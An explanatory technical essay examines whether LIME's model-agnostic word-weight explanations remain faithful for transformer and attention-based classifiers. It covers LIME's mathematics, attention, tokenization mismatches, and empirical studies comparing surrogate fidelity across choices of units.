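# Whether LIME explanations stay model-agnostic for deep networks with attention

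## How LIME explains a prediction and how attention processes text

Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations (LIME) is a method for explaining a single prediction of a classifier, a machine-learning program that sorts inputs such as reviews or photographs into classes. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* to help people judge whether to trust a prediction. A LIME explanation is a short list of words or image regions, each with a number showing how much it raised or lowered the prediction. In the paper's opening example, a model predicts that a patient has the flu. The explanation lists "sneeze" and "headache" as evidence for the flu and "no fatigue" as evidence against it, and a doctor can check that list against medical knowledge.

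LIME is model-agnostic in that it treats the classifier as a black box, sending inputs and reading outputs without examining what happens in between. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020) point out in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* that users don't need to know the model's architecture as long as they can query it a large number of times. According to *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026), LIME remains popular because it is model-agnostic and fast, despite documented instability from one run to the next.

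None of the classifiers in the 2016 experiments used attention. They were mostly older designs such as decision trees, random forests and support vector machines, plus one neural network for images. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) presented the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need*. It is a network built from layers of attention, in which each word's effect depends on the words around it, and it is now the standard design for language models. LIME can produce an explanation for a transformer because it needs only the model's outputs. But that explanation is a sum with one fixed number per word, and it is less clear that such a sum tells anyone much about a transformer.

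### How LIME builds an explanation

LIME starts from units that a person can understand. These are the distinct words in a text, or the super-pixels in an image, which are connected patches of similar pixels. The interpretable representation is a list with one entry per unit, 1 if the unit is kept and 0 if it is removed. The model usually receives a different format, such as long vectors of numbers or a grid of colour values, and an explanation in those terms would be useless to most readers. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore write $x$ for the input in the model's format and $x'$ for its list of 1s and 0s. For the original input, every entry of $x'$ is 1.

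Next, LIME draws several thousand random masks. A mask, written $z'$, is one setting of the on/off list. For each mask, LIME picks at random how many units to remove, then which ones. It then turns the mask back into a real input $z$. For text, it deletes the chosen words or replaces them with a placeholder, and for images, it paints the chosen super-pixels grey. The black box receives each altered input and returns a number $f(z)$, normally the probability of the class being explained. If there are several classes, LIME explains each separately.

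The rest of the procedure uses only these outputs as data. LIME does not use the text's true label, so it can explain a wrong prediction as readily as a right one.

A copy with most of its words missing resembles the original less than a copy with one word missing, and LIME counts it for less. The weight comes from an exponential kernel:

$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

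Here $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ is a width that someone has to choose. A small width gives meaningful weight only to copies close to the original, while a very large one weights all copies about equally. For text, the standard software uses the cosine distance between the mask and the all-ones list, which is $1-\sqrt{m/d}$ when $m$ of the $d$ distinct words remain. As Mardaoui and Garreau note, the weight therefore depends only on how many distinct words are removed. For example, removing "not" moves a sentence exactly as far from the original as removing "the".

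The masks and their weights together make up the neighbourhood that "local" in LIME's name refers to. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a mathematical survey of methods that explain predictions as sums, treats locality as a modelling assumption about which altered inputs should count as nearby. A different kernel gives different explanations.

The last step fits a surrogate, a simple model $g$ that imitates the black box on the neighbourhood. Ribeiro and colleagues state the whole task as one minimisation:

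$$\xi(x) = \underset{g \in G}{\arg\min}\; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

$G$ is a family of readable models. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ imitates $f$ near $x$, and $\Omega(g)$ measures how complicated $g$ is. The formula leaves room for decision trees or lists of rules, but the inventors worked with weighted sums and so does nearly everyone else. The loss is then a weighted squared error:

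$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z,\,z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2, \qquad g(z') = w_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{d} w_j z'_j$$

The weights $w_j$ are the explanation. (The 2016 paper leaves out the constant $w_0$, but the software fits one, and without it the surrogate would have to return zero for an empty text.)

A sum over two hundred words is no easier to read than the model itself, so $\Omega$ limits the explanation to $K$ words. It is zero if at most $K$ words have a non-zero weight and infinite otherwise. Ribeiro and colleagues set $K$ to 10 in their simulated experiments, and to 6 when they asked people to choose between two classifiers. Finding the best $K$ words exactly would mean trying every combination, and there are about ten billion ways to pick 10 words out of 50. They instead used a shortcut they call K-Lasso. It first selects $K$ words using lasso, a form of regression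 that penalises the absolute size of the weights and so drives many of them to exactly zero. It then sets the weights of those words with an ordinary least-squares fit.

The released LIME package differs a little from the paper. Its documentation lists defaults of 10 words and 5,000 altered copies for text. The package first fits all the words, keeps those with the largest weights, and fits again using ridge regression, which adds a small penalty on the squared weights. Mardaoui and Garreau judge that penalty negligible for texts with a few dozen distinct words, because the error term is summed over thousands of copies. The fitting routine returns the weights, the constant, the surrogate's prediction for the original text, and $R^2$, which is the share of the variation in the black box's outputs that the surrogate reproduces.

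An example from LIME's inventors shows how the list of words can expose a flawed classifier. They trained a support vector machine to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of unseen posts correctly. But LIME's explanation of one prediction gave large weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The explanation revealed that the classifier relied on words from the post headers, a problem that could not be seen from its accuracy alone.

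### A two-word example

Suppose the whole text is the review "Superb fun", and the black box returns the probability that a review is positive, calculated as 0.1, plus 0.6 if "superb" is present, plus 0.2 if "fun" is present. LIME has no access to that rule, so it can only try the four possible masks and read the outputs. The last column gives the kernel weight at the software's default width for text.

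| "superb" | "fun" | Black box output | Kernel weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.0003 |

The surrogate has three parameters: $w_0$, $w_1$ for "superb" and $w_2$ for "fun". With $w_0 = 0.1$, $w_1 = 0.6$ and $w_2 = 0.2$, it matches all four outputs, so the weighted squared error is zero and $R^2$ is 1. No other values achieve zero error, so the fit recovers the hidden rule exactly. The kernel weights made no difference because the error is zero at every point.

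This works because the black box is additive, meaning its output is a constant plus a fixed contribution from each word present. Adding "superb" raises the output by 0.6 whether "fun" is present (from 0.3 to 0.9) or absent (from 0.1 to 0.7). If the two increases had differed, the words would have interacted, and no three numbers could have matched all four rows.

Limiting the number of words can distort the weights even in this simple case. Suppose $K = 1$ and LIME keeps "superb" and drops "fun". If each mask counts once, with the kernel weights in the table, the best surrogate is roughly 0.30 plus 0.53 for "superb". Part of the effect of "fun" has gone into the constant, and part has lowered the weight of "superb" from 0.6. The black box has not changed, and with equal kernel weights the fit would have kept the weight of "superb" at 0.6.

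### From words to vectors

A transformer does arithmetic on vectors, so text must first be converted into vectors. The first step is to split the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common word is usually one token, and a rare word is split into several. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) built the transformer BERT at Google, and researchers have since adapted it to many classification tasks. It has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens.

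Each token in the vocabulary has its own vector, called an embedding. In the smaller of the two main BERT models, an embedding is 768 numbers long. Training sets these numbers, and they stay fixed afterward, so "light" has the same embedding in every text.

Attention on its own does not account for word order, because it sums contributions from all the tokens, and a sum is the same in any order. Transformers therefore add a second vector to each embedding to encode the token's position. Vaswani and colleagues built these vectors from sine and cosine waves of different frequencies. They also tried learned position vectors and got nearly identical results. To support tasks that compare two sentences, BERT adds a third vector that marks which sentence a token belongs to.

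### Attention

An attention layer computes a new vector for every position in the text. It first multiplies the vector at each position by three matrices, whose entries the network learned in training, and gets three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update position $i$, the layer takes the query $q_i$ and compares it with the key $k_j$ of every position $j$, including its own. The comparison is a dot product, which is large when two vectors point in similar directions. The layer divides the result by the square root of the keys' length $d_k$, to stop the scores growing with the size of the vectors. It then converts the scores into attention weights:

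$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}{\sum_{u} \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_u / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}$$

The softmax performs this conversion. The exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by the total makes the weights for position $i$ sum to one. The output for position $i$ is the weighted average of all the value vectors, $\sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$. Tokens whose keys match the query well contribute most to this average.

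The softmax makes each token's attention weight depend on the scores of all the tokens. If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their attention weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Removing the first token while keeping the other two scores the same raises the remaining weights to 0.73 and 0.27, about three times their former values.

Researchers disagree about whether attention weights explain a prediction. Jain and Wallace argued in 2019 that they do not. *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) disputed their experiments, and *There is More to Attention* (2025) describes the debate as ongoing.

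A layer normally runs several of these operations, called attention heads, in parallel, each with its own three matrices. The original transformer had 8 heads per layer, and the smaller BERT model has 12. Another matrix combines the heads' outputs into one vector per position. The layer adds this vector to the position's previous one, which carries the old content forward, and then passes the result through a small feed-forward network. That network processes each position separately, and only attention moves information between positions.

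That makes the vectors contextual. In "a light meal" and "a light switch", the word "light" is in the same position, so the same vector enters BERT's first layer there. By the end of the layer the two vectors differ, because one average included the value vector of "meal" and the other that of "switch". From here on, the vector at a word's position depends on the whole text, and calling it "the vector for light" is shorthand.

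BERT uses context from both sides, but in GPT models each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. In the same example, the vector at "light" is therefore the same in both phrases at every layer, and the vectors first differ at the next word.

These networks stack several attention layers. Vaswani and colleagues used 6 in the part of their network that reads the input, and the two main BERT models have 12 and 24. The second layer calculates its queries, keys and values from vectors that already depend on the whole text. Its attention weights therefore depend on the text less directly than the first layer's, and the third layer's weights depend on it less directly still. An attention layer connects the first word to the last in a single step, whereas earlier recurrent networks passed information along the text one word at a time.

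### From attention to a prediction

A classifier must give one answer for the whole text, but the layers produce one vector per token. BERT therefore adds a special classification token, which stands for no word, to the front of every input. Its vector is the same for every text when it enters the first layer, so any information it later holds about a particular review comes through attention. After the last layer, one matrix turns this vector into a score for each class, and a second softmax turns the scores into probabilities. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024) explains that GPT-style classifiers use the last token's vector instead. That token is the only one that can draw on the whole text.

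The smallest complete version fits on one line. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, study a classifier with a single attention layer and $H$ heads:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{H} \sum_{h=1}^{H} W^{(h)} \sum_{t} \alpha_t^{(h)} v_t^{(h)}$$

Here $\alpha_t^{(h)}$ is the attention weight that head $h$ assigns to token $t$ from the position of the classification token, $v_t^{(h)}$ is that token's value vector, and $W^{(h)}$ is a row of learned numbers that turns the average into a score. A review counts as positive if $f(x)$ is above zero. The model leaves out the feed-forward network and the step that adds the old vector back, and its single layer rules out the build-up described above. Although $f(x)$ is written as a sum with one term per token, every $\alpha_t^{(h)}$ has all the other tokens in its denominator, and Lopardo and colleagues call even this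 model highly non-linear.

LIME treats the whole model, from tokenization to the final softmax, as a single function $f$. It runs the 5,000 altered reviews through $f$ and gets one probability for each.

### Images as tokens

Attention takes a sequence of vectors, which need not come from words. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Vision Transformer, which cuts an image into a grid of square patches, flattens each patch into a list of pixel values, and multiplies the list by a learned matrix to get an embedding. The model adds position vectors and a classification token, then feeds the sequence to a standard transformer. With patches 16 pixels wide, an image of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 196 patch tokens. The paper's best model, first trained on 303 million images, correctly classified 88.55% of the test images in ImageNet, a standard benchmark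 with a thousand classes.

In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues had explained a different type of image network, Google's Inception. It is a convolutional network, which combines neighbouring pixels first and distant ones only in later layers. For one picture of an acoustic guitar, its top guess was "electric guitar", with a probability of 0.32. LIME's ten super-pixels for that class highlighted the fretboard, which made the mistake seem reasonable. Explaining a prediction from this network took around ten minutes.

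A Vision Transformer has very little of the image's layout built in, unlike a convolutional network, which has it built into every layer. From the first layer, attention can combine information from any of the patches. At the start of training, the position vectors carry no information about which patches are adjacent, so the network has to learn this from the data.

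## What "model-agnostic" promises

The "model-agnostic" in LIME's name can refer to three claims. The first is that the method needs only a model's inputs and outputs. The second is that it returns an explanation for any model. The third, and most demanding, is that its explanations are about as faithful for one kind of model as for another.

Ribeiro and colleagues used "model-agnostic" to mean that an explainer should be able to explain any model and should therefore treat the model as a black box. Ten years later the usual definition is much the same. *Learning to Explain* (2026), which proposes a rival approach based on attention patterns, describes model-agnostic methods as those that require only input-output access. But the abstract of the LIME paper also describes a technique that explains "any classifier in an interpretable and faithful manner", which a reader could easily take as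 a promise that the explanations will be equally good for every model.

Access and applicability hold by construction for attention networks, because a transformer classifier returns a number for each altered input, just as a decision tree does. The number can be a probability or, as the LIME paper also allows, a yes or no coded as 1 or 0. The fitting step always produces a result, because a least-squares problem always has a solution. Leemann and colleagues ran LIME on BERT, GPT-2 and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and report about four seconds for an explanation based on 5,000 altered copies. The expense of querying can become an obstacle with larger models. *Focus-LIME* (2026), which adapts the method to language models that read very long texts, treats it as a critical constraint. LIME still works on these models, but the expense limits how often people can use it.

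LIME can run on any classifier, but that doesn't guarantee a meaningful explanation. If a classifier ignored its input and returned a random number every time, LIME would still list ten words with weights, and only an $R^2$ near zero would show the reader that they mean nothing. The dispute is over whether LIME explains transformers as well as it explains other models, and the fact that it runs on them is little evidence that it does.

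Even that claim is incomplete without a specified measure. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) examines cases in which two criteria rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders, and concludes that the choice between criteria cannot be treated as neutral.

### Which benefits need equal quality

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) made the general case for model-agnostic explanation in a short position paper, *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*. They argued against using only models simple enough to read directly, which they called the prevailing solution. They gave five reasons to separate the explanation from the model, and some of these depend much more than others on explanations being equally good for every model.

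Representation flexibility, the freedom to explain in words a model that works on embeddings, doesn't need it at all. Access alone makes it possible.

Explanation flexibility is the freedom to suit the explanation to the reader. The position paper cites one user who found 41 rules overwhelming and another who patiently worked through 29,050. A black-box method can explain the same model briefly to the first and at length to the second. Trading length against accuracy sensibly requires measuring fidelity, but fidelity needn't be equal across models.

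Model flexibility means that developers can pick whatever model is most accurate. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of sentiment classification, where they say no short set of rules, decision tree or additive model could be accurate enough, partly because of word interactions such as negation. Yet LIME then offers an additive model as the explanation. Their answer is that the explanation is local, so an additive model that fails for the whole language may still work around one sentence. If so, the developer needs LIME to be adequately faithful to the chosen model, which is a weaker requirement than equal fidelity to all models.

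The last two benefits require more than the others. The position paper calls switching models "trivial" because users keep the same style of explanation and need no retraining. But if a company replaces a support vector machine with a transformer and the explanations' fidelity drops, the bar chart of words will still look the same, and users will go on trusting it as they have learned to.

Comparing two models by their explanations depends most directly on those explanations being of equal quality. If "refund" gets a weight of −0.30 in one model's explanation and −0.10 in another's, and both surrogates have an $R^2$ of 0.95, the models probably treat the word differently. But if the second surrogate has an $R^2$ of 0.40, the second model may rely on "refund" just as heavily, in combinations with other words that a sum can't express. The difference in weights could then come from the models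 or from the fit, and the weights alone can't show which.

The position paper's illustration has this problem. It explains how two classifiers, a logistic regression on single words and an LSTM (a type of recurrent network), make predictions for the sentence "This is not bad." For the LSTM, both "not" and "bad" receive positive weights, because only the two words together produce the positive prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues use the two charts to show that very different classifiers fit one readable format, but the bars mean different things. In the logistic regression, each word changes the score by a fixed amount whatever the other words are, while in the LSTM "bad" helps only because "not" is there. The LSTM had no attention, so this difficulty is older than transformers.

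In the LIME paper's experiments, people did choose well between models. In one, Ribeiro and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to choose between two classifiers of posts about atheism and Christianity. The classifier that relied on words from the post headers scored 94% on the usual test set but only 57.3% on a new set of web pages. The other, trained on cleaned data, scored 88.6% and 69.0%. The explanations helped people choose the second classifier despite its lower test accuracy. But both classifiers were support vector machines of the same type, and a companion experiment with simulated users compared random forests with each other, so neither experiment could show what happens when fidelity differs between two kinds of model.

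*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compares the explanations of pairs of models that gave the same answers on a dataset, with 93,510 comparisons over 24 datasets. Most of the work used SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features by averaging each one's effect over many combinations of the others. In 35.4% of the comparisons, the two models' feature rankings had a correlation below 0.5. Pairs from the same family, such as two tree-based models, agreed much more than pairs from different families, and this pattern also held for LIME.

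Thackshanaramana takes "model-agnostic" to imply that an explanation should reflect the data and not the architecture. This is a stranger requirement than equally good explanations for every model, since an explanation of a model ought to change when the model does. The paired models also matched only in their yes-or-no answers on the dataset, so their probabilities could differ, and so could their answers to the altered inputs LIME relies on. The differences between their explanations may therefore be correct. The study does establish that people who compare models across families will often see different explanations and need other evidence to know why.

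### The limits LIME's inventors stated

Ribeiro and colleagues never claimed outright that LIME explains every model equally well, and the LIME paper describes two ways it can fall short. First, the interpretable representation may be unable to express the model's reason. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", for example, no list of present and absent super-pixels can express why, however well the surrogate fits, because the brown tint covers the whole picture. Second, if the model is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no weighted sum that explains it faithfully.

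"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, proposes estimating the surrogate's faithfulness on the altered copies and showing the estimate to the user. The estimate could also be used to choose between families of surrogates, for example by replacing a weighted sum with a small decision tree where the tree fits better. The paper leaves this for future work because linear explanations had worked well for several black boxes. One supporting test used models that relied on at most ten features for any prediction, so the right answer was known. LIME found over 90% of those features for both logistic regression and decision trees. Decision trees are not additive, so the linear surrogate picked out most of the right words despite having the wrong form. However, a shallow model that uses at most ten features is far simpler than a transformer.

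The position paper also includes the option of withholding an explanation that isn't accurate enough, which it calls "failing gracefully". Similarly, *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) considers local surrogates most reliable when the model is nearly linear in the chosen neighbourhood, and recommends that users state the neighbourhood and report the goodness of fit.

A single fidelity score is not enough to judge a LIME explanation. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) points out that fidelity averages the error over the whole neighbourhood, while a reader mostly relies on the explanation for inputs that keep the features it names. In the paper's experiments, LIME had better overall fidelity than a competing method called MIP, but its error on those inputs was 1.3 times MIP's at the median and six times MIP's on one credit dataset.

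### The critics' argument

The case against LIME's weighted sums for transformers goes roughly like this:

1. Every family of surrogates suits some models and not others.
2. Weighted sums suit some architectures, and attention is not one of them.
3. So choosing a weighted sum means making an assumption about the model, and for transformers the assumption is false.

The general claim about surrogates has the firmest support. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that eight popular explanation methods, including LIME, all approximate the black box with a simple function near one input. The methods differ only in the neighbourhood and in how they measure error. The distance between a black box $f$ and a family of surrogates $G$ is then the worst error that even the best member must make somewhere:

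$$d(f,G) = \min_{g \in G}\; \max_{x}\; \ell(f,g,x)$$

Here $\ell$ is the error at input $x$. Han and colleagues derive from this what they call a no-free-lunch theorem, which states that however good an explanation is in one neighbourhood, its error reaches at least $d(f,G)$ in another. This is because any surrogate LIME returns has an error of at least $d(f,G)$ at some input, and therefore in any neighbourhood that includes that input. The bound is zero only if $f$ belongs to $G$, as in the "Superb fun" example.

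The theorem is about neighbourhoods rather than architectures. It doesn't rule out a tiny error in the neighbourhood LIME uses, even when $d(f,G)$ is large.

Han and colleagues also object to LIME's on/off inputs. A surrogate that takes 1s and 0s can't approximate a model that takes continuous numbers, because the two functions have different inputs. If a model multiplies a feature by 2 and the feature's value is 3, LIME reports 6, which is the feature's contribution relative to zero and not the model's coefficient. If a model computes $\sin(\pi x)$ and $x = 1$, the output is 0 whether the feature is on or off, so LIME gives the feature no weight, although the output rises to 1 at $x = 0.5$. This model is additive and has no attention, so the failure comes entirely from the on/off representation. For inputs that really are binary, Han and colleagues recommend methods like LIME. A defender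 of LIME can therefore treat a transformer plus a rule for removing words as one function of the on/off mask, and ask whether that function is close to a sum of the words' separate contributions.

Researchers already choose surrogates to suit particular models. *Interpreting Random Forests* (2026), for example, describes surrogate modelling as generally model-agnostic but uses mainly tree-based surrogates, because their structure resembles a random forest's.

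The claim about attention is more contestable. Leemann and colleagues match linear surrogates to linear models and to ReLU networks, which are piecewise linear. For transformers they propose a different surrogate with two numbers per token, and they prove that a slightly simplified transformer cannot compute a sum of token weights except in trivial cases. But the proof covers all texts up to a maximum length, while LIME needs the sum to hold only for altered copies of one text. A transformer that cannot compute such a sum across all texts may still come close to one on those copies. Testing this requires measuring how strongly words interact within single texts in trained transformers.

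It's also unclear that architecture is the right thing to blame. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, studied four families of models without attention. They prove that when features are independent, the share of a model's variation that any additive summary can capture depends only on the model and the data, not on the explanation method. They built artificial tasks in which that share ran from 100% down to about 25% simply by adding interactions. On this view, a transformer that has learned a nearly additive task might be easier to explain than a random forest that has learned a tangled one. (On real data, where features are correlated, the theoretical ceiling turned out to be leaky: 48% of the scores for the methods it should have limited were above it.)

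Training can matter as well. *Joint Explainability-Performance Optimization With Surrogate Models for AI-Driven Edge Services* (2025) trained black boxes so that simple surrogates could approximate them, and reports improvements of up to 98.5% in LIME's local fidelity on a housing dataset. Results can also differ between two transformers. In *Normalized AOPC* (2024), which adjusts deletion-test scores to make models comparable, the best explanation method scored 0.75 with a BERT classifier but 0.44 with one based on RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. This gap is evidence against the idea that explanations are equally good for every model. It is also evidence against any simple conclusion about attention, since both models use it.

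Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) criticize explanation methods more broadly in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They call an explanation informative if it narrows the set of functions the model could be to a set less able to fit random labels. A gradient, which gives the model's slope at one point, fails this test if we know only that the model is differentiable, because a function can always be bent slightly at that point to produce any slope without changing its values at other sampled points. The gradient becomes informative only if the model is known to be smooth enough. Günther and colleagues count LIME among gradient-based methods, but their proof uses the raw gradient and tabular data. LIME compares outputs over many masks that are far apart, so a tiny bend at one point wouldn't distort its explanation. They also show that an explanation guaranteed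 to hold over a whole region can be informative, and a fidelity score is a modest step toward such a guarantee.

Some researchers would keep the local surrogate and repair the removal step. *LIME-LLM* (2026) argues that masking single tokens often destroys a sentence's meaning in tasks such as detecting toxic language, where the meaning depends on several words in combination. It uses a language model to fill the gaps with fluent text, and reports more stable and plausible explanations than random perturbation gives. If such repairs also bring fidelity close to 1 on transformers, then much of the poor fit came from broken text rather than from the surrogate's additive form.

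Defenders can also dispute the conclusion. A weighted sum is an assumption, but users can test it using only the model's outputs and, if the fit is poor, try another surrogate without opening the black box. The two-number surrogate from Leemann and colleagues also needs no access to internals, although they recommend it only for models known to have attention-like behaviour and call it unsuitable for linear ones. The strength of this reply depends on whether fidelity scores reveal the bad cases.

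To show that attention itself causes LIME's poor fit, a study would have to compare a transformer with an equally accurate deep network that lacks attention, using the same training data, input units, rule for removing units and fidelity measure. If LIME fits both equally badly, the cause is local non-linearity in general, a limitation that "Why Should I Trust You?" already acknowledged in 2016.

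## The units LIME shows and the inputs the model receives

LIME explains a prediction with a list of words, while a transformer works with tokens, positions and vectors that depend on context. Whether this mismatch counts against LIME, even when the surrogate fits well, depends on what the list of words leaves out.

### From a mask back to a text

Call the step that turns a mask $z'$ back into a text $h_x$, with the subscript because LIME builds it afresh for every text $x$. The surrogate imitates the combined function

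$$F(z') = f\bigl(h_x(z')\bigr)$$

which depends on the cutting rule as well as on the classifier.

*bLIMEy* (Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) splits LIME into modules, one of which is the interpretable representation. It requires each mask to correspond to exactly one altered input, because otherwise the explanation picks up extra randomness. LIME meets this requirement for text but not for tables of numbers, where the representation gives only the range a value lies in and LIME has to draw a random number from that range.

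A mask doesn't record word order. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have the same three units. But Sokol and Flach (2020) point out in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations* that $h_x$ preserves the order, so the surviving words reach the model in their original sequence. LIME can therefore give "dog" different weights in the two sentences, but it can't show that order was the reason, since no mask swaps two words. Sokol and Flach suggest using groups of adjacent words as units to recover some of this information.

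By default, LIME keeps or removes all occurrences of a repeated word together. Suppose a review contains "not funny but not boring", and deleting the first "not" raises the probability of a positive review by 0.3, deleting the second lowers it by 0.3, and deleting both changes nothing, whatever other words are missing. LIME then gives "not" a weight of zero, although each "not" substantially affects the prediction.

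The package can also remove each occurrence of a word separately. LIME's documentation recommends this setting only if the classifier "uses word order in some way", which BERT and GPT models do, so by that advice the default is wrong for them. But the setting also makes the software replace each removed word with a made-up placeholder word instead of leaving a gap.

By default, the LIME package splits text at every character that isn't a letter, digit or underscore. It never removes punctuation from the copies it makes, so an exclamation mark can't appear in an explanation, even if the model relies on it heavily. "Isn't" becomes two units, "isn" and "t". In Chinese, which doesn't put spaces between words, all the text between two punctuation marks becomes a single unit unless the user supplies a better splitting function.

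### One sentence through two tokenizers

The table shows what two transformers receive when LIME deletes "not" from a short review. The BERT model is the version that lowercases all text. The mark ## means a token continues the previous one, and ␣ stands for a space. The table omits BERT's special tokens at the start and end.

| Text | BERT's tokens | GPT-2's tokens |
|---|---|---|
| "This GPU is not bad!" | this, gp, ##u, is, not, bad, ! | This, ␣GPU, ␣is, ␣not, ␣bad, ! |
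| The same without "not" | this, gp, ##u, is, bad, ! | This, ␣GPU, ␣is, ␣, ␣bad, ! |

LIME splits this sentence into five units, while BERT splits it into seven tokens. The unit "GPU" covers two tokens, which LIME can only switch on or off together. No unit covers the exclamation mark, so LIME cannot switch it off. BERT's tokenizer split "GPU" by taking the longest piece at the start of the word that was in its vocabulary, then doing the same with the remainder.

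Deleting "not" leaves two spaces in a row, which tokenizers handle differently. *Normalization and pre-tokenization*, part of a Hugging Face course, runs a sentence with a double space through three tokenizers. BERT's and T5's ignore the extra space, while GPT-2's turns it into a token.

The same deletion affects the two networks differently. In BERT, "bad" moves from sixth place to fifth, so its position vector changes even though the word is still there. In GPT-2, "bad" keeps its place, and a lone space occupies the position where "not" was. The shift in BERT gets much larger in long texts. LIME deletes about half of the distinct words on average, so the last word of a 100-word review typically moves around fifty positions closer to the start.

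Deletion can also change how a tokenizer handles the text next to the gap. T5's tokenizer first splits text only at spaces, so "Hello," with its comma starts out as one piece. If LIME deletes "Hello", the comma becomes its own piece. BERT's tokenizer separates punctuation first, so the comma is the same token either way.

Nobody seems to have worked out how much this matters. Lopardo and colleagues give the most careful mathematical treatment of LIME on attention, using a one-layer attention classifier, but they assume that each word is exactly one token. They list the interaction between word removal and subword tokenizers as future work. They also assume that no word repeats, although their formula still matched LIME's output well on a review with 99 tokens and 71 distinct words.

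The vectors inside the network match LIME's list of words even less closely. In BERT, deleting "not" changes the vectors at "bad", "GPU" and "is" in every layer, but the mask entry for "bad" stays 1. The later layers work with something closer to "bad as it reads after 'not'", which has no entry in the list. The weight LIME gives a word therefore reflects every way that removing it affects the output, including through changes to the vectors of all the other words.

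### Is the mismatch a defect?

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately let the units LIME shows differ from the inputs the model receives, because readable units are the reason to use LIME. In 2016 they used one type of explanation for random forests, support vector machines, neural networks, linear models and nearest-neighbour classifiers, which work very differently internally.

A defender can add that if a weighted sum predicts $F$ accurately, it predicts how deleting words changes the transformer's output, whatever happens inside the network. The reader doesn't need to know that the model received "GPU" as two tokens to understand the effect of deleting the word.

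Sokol and Flach write that the interpretable representation "defines the question that the explanation answers". With LIME's default units for text, the question is roughly whether the probability rises or falls when every copy of a word is removed and the other words stay in order. That is a sensible question about a transformer, but finding out whether the second "not" mattered, or whether word order did, requires other units. Sokol and Flach complain that people often reuse a default representation without checking which question it defines.

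LIME returns a weight for every unit even when the model's behaviour has nothing to do with those units. Suppose a classifier ignores meaning and adds 0.1 to its score for each word, so that longer reviews score higher. For a review of five different words, LIME gives each word a weight of 0.1, and $R^2$ is exactly 1. These weights perfectly predict the effect of deleting words. But a reader who sees "is" listed as evidence for a positive review will draw the wrong conclusion, and neither the bar chart nor the fidelity score shows that the classifier only counts words.

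This example weakens the claim that judging the surrogate on outputs is enough, because the surrogate can fit the masked texts perfectly while the units don't reveal the reason for the model's output. It doesn't show that words are the wrong units for transformers in general, since a classifier that only counts words doesn't need attention. The mismatch does harm when the model relies on something that no unit isolates, and experiments are needed to find out how often that happens.

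### One network, several sets of units

In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) ran the best-controlled of these experiments, keeping the classifier fixed and changing only the units. They trained a ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, on 320,000 scanned pages from RVL-CDIP, a benchmark with 16 document categories. They then explained its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms, which it often confused.

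SLIC and Quickshift are standard methods for dividing a photograph into super-pixels. Telnoff and colleagues compared them with units suited to documents, which they made by using text-recognition software to draw a box around each piece of text. They also tried a plain grid and combinations of boxes and grids. In every case, LIME used between 100 and 8,000 altered copies, each with an average of half its units blacked out at random, and fitted a weighted sum to the results.

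The study used four measures. $R^2$ measures the surrogate's fidelity. Agreement between runs is the average rank correlation between explanations of the same page computed with different random masks. The insertion score starts from a black page, restores the units from most to least important, and averages the model's probability as they are restored, so higher is better. The deletion score blacks out the units in the same order, so lower is better.

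| Units | $R^2$ | Agreement between runs | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLIC | 0.218 | 0.792 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| Quickshift | 0.389 | 0.432 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| Text boxes | 0.557 | 0.933 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.508 | 0.975 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
| Text boxes plus one background unit | 0.571 | 0.875 | 0.179 | 0.359 |

Changing the units raised $R^2$ from 0.218 to 0.557 on the same network, so much of the poor fit came from the segmentation. Someone who had run LIME only with SLIC might have concluded that this ResNet was too non-linear for a weighted sum to approximate. A low $R^2$ on a transformer may also be partly due to the choice of units.

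The measures also disagree. Quickshift's surrogate fits better than SLIC's by $R^2$, but Quickshift does far worse on insertion, and its explanations changed much more from run to run. Its insertion and deletion scores are nearly equal, so by this test its rankings carried almost no information. A random ranking would also give equal scores on average, because restoring random units and removing random units produce the same kinds of partly black page.

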